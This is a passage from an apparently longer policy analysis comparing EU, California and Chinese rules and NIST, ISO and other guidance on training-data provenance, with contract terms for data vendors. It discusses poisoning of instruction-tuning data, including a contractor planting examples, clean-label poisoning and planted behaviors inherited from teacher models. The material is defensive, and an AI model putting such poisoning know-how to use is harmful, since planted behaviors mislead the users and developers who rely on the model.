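These disclosure rules arguably serve copyright and transparency more than data integrity. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) gives the EU summary's stated goals as transparency and helping people exercise their rights, especially over intellectual property and personal data. The Commission's notice also mentions cultural diversity, research and competition, but not tampering.

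Two developers that buy the same kinds of data from the same sources could write identical, completely accurate summaries under both the EU and the California rules. This could happen even if one checks its contractors and seals its files, while the other does neither and trains on 100 poisoned examples.

Supporters of disclosure reasonably reply that people can't respond to a poisoned source unless they know who used it. Jacqui Irwin, the main sponsor of AB 2013, said the law would help people judge their confidence in a system and take steps to address its shortcomings, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. If researchers discovered that a public dataset was poisoned, they could search the published summaries and warn users of the affected models. Having to publish a summary also gives developers a reason to record where their data came from.

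The reply works best for machine-written data. The EU template requires developers to name any general-purpose model on the market that generated training examples, however few. If a widely used teacher model turned out to have a planted behavior, outsiders could list the models that might have inherited it. The reply is weaker for public instruction datasets, because most are too small for the template to require their names. California's law has no such threshold, but developers have interpreted it loosely. OpenAI's disclosure groups its data into sources such as public material, partnerships, users and human trainers, and synthetic data, which are too broad for anyone to trace one poisoned dataset.

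The critics are therefore right about the purpose of these rules and mostly right about their effect. A developer could make its summary more useful by including the root hash of its instruction-tuning dataset, so that an assessor could later check the dataset against it. The EU template already has boxes for voluntary comments where the hash could go.

### Companies that fine-tune a model

A company that fine-tunes someone else's general-purpose model can become the legal provider of the resulting model, but this rarely happens. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold of one-third of the computation used to train the original model. Instruction tuning usually takes far less, about 0.2% in the small-model experiment described earlier. A company that tunes a large model on the 100,000-example dataset would therefore not have to publish a summary.

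If a company did cross the threshold, its summary would cover only the data it added, so the 3% rule would apply to a much smaller total. If the 40,000 public examples were all about the same length, the company would have to name and link to any dataset that supplied more than 1,200 of them. Its summary would be much more informative than the original developer's.

California's law covers many more fine-tuners than the EU's. It counts an update as substantial if the update materially changes what a system does or how well it performs, and fine-tuning can qualify. A three-person company that offers its tuned chatbot to Californians may therefore have to publish documentation that the EU wouldn't require.

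The duties increase if the company puts the model to a high-risk use. For example, if it adapts a general-purpose AI system to rank job applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system under the European Commission's *Article 25*, because it has changed the system's purpose. The original provider then has to supply technical documentation, explain known failures and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The company should check for such a restriction before it starts tuning.

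From December 2027, that company will also have to comply with Articles 10 and 15. The European Commission's *Article 10* requires suitable practices for managing training data, covering where the data came from, how people collected, labelled and cleaned it, and its possible biases and gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. A team with a good provenance record for every example would already have much of the evidence it needs. But Article 10 doesn't mention tampering, and a clean-label poisoned example may contain no error.

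The European Commission's *Article 15* requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attempts to manipulate the training data. It also covers attacks on pretrained components, such as a downloaded base model. It doesn't specify how many poisoned examples a system should withstand or which tests are sufficient. A company could use the planning figure of 100 to justify its choices, but regulators don't have to accept it.

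The wording of Article 15 also leaves some doubt about whether it covers contractors. Its section on cybersecurity begins with attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system, which may not describe contractor 112, who had permission to submit examples. But the sentence on data poisoning refers to attacks on the training data without specifying who carries them out. Protecting the data from outsiders but not from the people paid to write it would make little sense, so a company should assume that contractors are included.

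### Deployers

A deployer that neither trains nor modifies the model has the least control over the model's training data. Under the AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and report serious incidents. They have no general right to inspect the training data.

A deployer therefore has to get any further protection by contract. It should ask for a contact for reporting odd behaviour, an earlier model version it can return to, and prompt notice if the provider withdraws a training source. It should also test the model on its own tasks. A company that uses a model to summarise product reviews, for example, is well placed to notice that one shop keeps appearing in the summaries, which the developer may never see.

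### Data vendors

The law barely mentions data vendors. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, stresses that this rule covers suppliers of inputs as well as the companies that sell or use the finished system.

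It is less clear whether training data counts as one of those inputs. The article lists AI systems, models, tools, services, components and processes, but not data. The explanatory text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88* does refer to suppliers who contribute to model training and retraining. A vendor that recruits people to write examples to order is probably supplying a service. A company that sells a ready-made dataset is less clearly covered, though a developer could argue that the dataset is a component.

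The July 2026 amendment added fines for "providers and operators" that break this part of Article 25. The Act defines operators as providers, product manufacturers, deployers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives. A company that only sells data is none of these, so the fine may fall on the developer when the vendor refuses to cooperate. Developers therefore have good reason to settle the terms before buying data. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for such contracts, but the list of what they might cover also omits data.

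### China's rules on annotation and training data

China's rules are more specific about the people who prepare data. The binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They require providers to use data from lawful sources, write clear annotation rules, train annotators and check samples of their work for accuracy. If regulators inspect a service, the provider must explain the source, size and type of its training data, as well as its annotation rules.

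Two Chinese national standards published in April 2025 give more detail. GB/T 45674 covers the security of annotation, including the platform or tool, the rules, the annotators and checks on their work. GB/T 45652 covers the security of data for pretraining and "optimisation training", which includes fine-tuning, at every stage of handling. Both are recommended standards, marked GB/T, rather than mandatory ones, marked GB.

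The standards therefore bind a company only if a contract or another rule makes them binding. Even without that, they may matter in practice, because services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment, and a provider that follows the national standards will probably satisfy the assessors more easily. Developers elsewhere could use GB/T 45674 as a checklist for vendors, since European and American rules contain little about annotators.

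### Voluntary guidance on security and quality

*AI Data Security* gives the most practical advice on tampering. It recommends using reliable sources, keeping a signed record of where data came from and how it changed, hashing data during storage and transfer, digitally signing approved revisions, encrypting data, controlling access and regularly assessing risks. It also suggests asking suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material. Such a certificate helps assign blame, but it covers only known problems, so a vendor that never looks for poisoned examples can sign it honestly.

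The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published two relevant documents. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and describes defences and their limitations. It is mainly useful for agreeing on terms. If a contract forbids only "malicious data", the parties may disagree about whether that covers a correct answer with a planted brand name. Using NIST's definitions of poisoning and backdoors would help to avoid such disputes.

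NIST's other document, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), recommends that developers analyse data for signs of poisoning and tampering before training, fine-tuning or testing with it. It also recommends that they track the data's provenance where known and document which data has no known provenance. Documenting unknown provenance is easy and more honest than guessing.

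The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for analytics and machine learning. Its main parts, published in 2024 and 2025, deal with terminology, quality measures, management, working processes and governance. The series can help a team organise labelling and measure errors. But a buyer shouldn't take a certificate of data quality as evidence that the data hasn't been tampered with.

### The rules and guidance compared

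| Rule or guidance | Origin records | Tamper protection | Contributor checks | Audit | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules (from December 2027) | Yes | Yes, where appropriate | Only as part of managing data collection and labelling | Assessment before sale, often by the provider itself | Serious incidents |
| EU general-purpose model rules | Broad public summary and fuller confidential records | Adequate cybersecurity, for systemic-risk models only | No | Regulators can request documents | Serious incidents, for systemic-risk models only |
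| California's AB 2013 | Broad public summary | No | No | No | No |
| China's Interim Measures | Lawful sources, explained to regulators on request | No specific rule on poisoning | Training and sample checks | Regulators can inspect | Unlawful content |
| GB/T 45674 and GB/T 45652 (voluntary) | Part of secure data handling | Security of tools and data | Yes, in detail for annotators | Methods for assessing compliance | Not a main subject |
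| *AI Data Security* (voluntary) | Yes, with signed records | Yes, in detail | Mostly through assurances from suppliers | Regular risk assessments | Not a main subject |
| NIST's taxonomy and development profile (voluntary) | Yes, including gaps | Checks for poisoning before use | No detailed procedure | Evidence of secure development | Plans for responding to vulnerabilities |
| ISO/IEC 5259 (voluntary) | Part of data quality | Not a main subject | Guidance on labelling | Quality measures and governance | Not a main subject |

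The rules in the table are weakest on incident reporting, because none of them requires a vendor to warn its other customers about a contributor who planted examples. Rules on checking contributors are also weak outside China. A developer that wants such warnings or checks from a vendor has to write them into the contract.

### What a vendor contract should settle

The vendor should name every subcontractor that will recruit contributors or write, review or store examples, and get approval before adding another. The same terms should bind all of them. Each contributor must also keep the same ID number across subcontractors, or someone could get round the limit on examples per person by working for two of them.

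**Right to audit.** The contract should list what the developer may see, such as submission times, edit histories, review decisions and the hashes recorded when contributors submitted their work. A clause that only allows "reasonable audits" can lead to a dispute over what is reasonable just when the developer needs to investigate. The developer should be able to choose the sample and add its own known-answer questions without notice. The right should last for as long as the developer uses models trained on the data, because planted behavior may go unnoticed for years.

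**Breach notice.** The EU's GDPR generally gives an organisation 72 hours to notify the regulator of a personal data breach, but an intruder may alter training examples without touching personal data. The contract should therefore define a breach to include stolen signing keys, shared accounts, suspected changes to examples and unauthorised write access, which was a concern after the Mercor breach. A first notice within 24 hours, listing the deliveries that might be affected, would let a developer postpone a training run while the vendor investigates.

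**AI use by workers.** The contract should say which uses of AI are allowed, which ones contributors must declare and which are forbidden. It should also make reporting a problem cheaper for the vendor than hiding it. Suppose a contributor's 100 examples cost $2,000, and the vendor discovers that a chatbot wrote ten of them. If the vendor reports this, it replaces the ten for $200. If it hides the problem and the developer finds out, it refunds the full $2,000. Hiding the problem then costs more on average if the chance of discovery is above 10%. A person should review the evidence before anyone loses pay, and the contract shouldn't demand the kind of intrusive monitoring that led to the noyb complaints.

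The parties also need to decide who pays for the damage. Vendors often limit their liability to the price of the faulty goods, which for contractor 112 would be $2,000. The developer might spend far more on the investigation, retraining and notices to customers. Few vendors would accept unlimited liability for one contributor, but the developer could ask for a cap equal to the value of the whole contract, or $600,000 for 30,000 examples at $20 each. That would give the vendor a much stronger reason to check its contributors' work before delivery.
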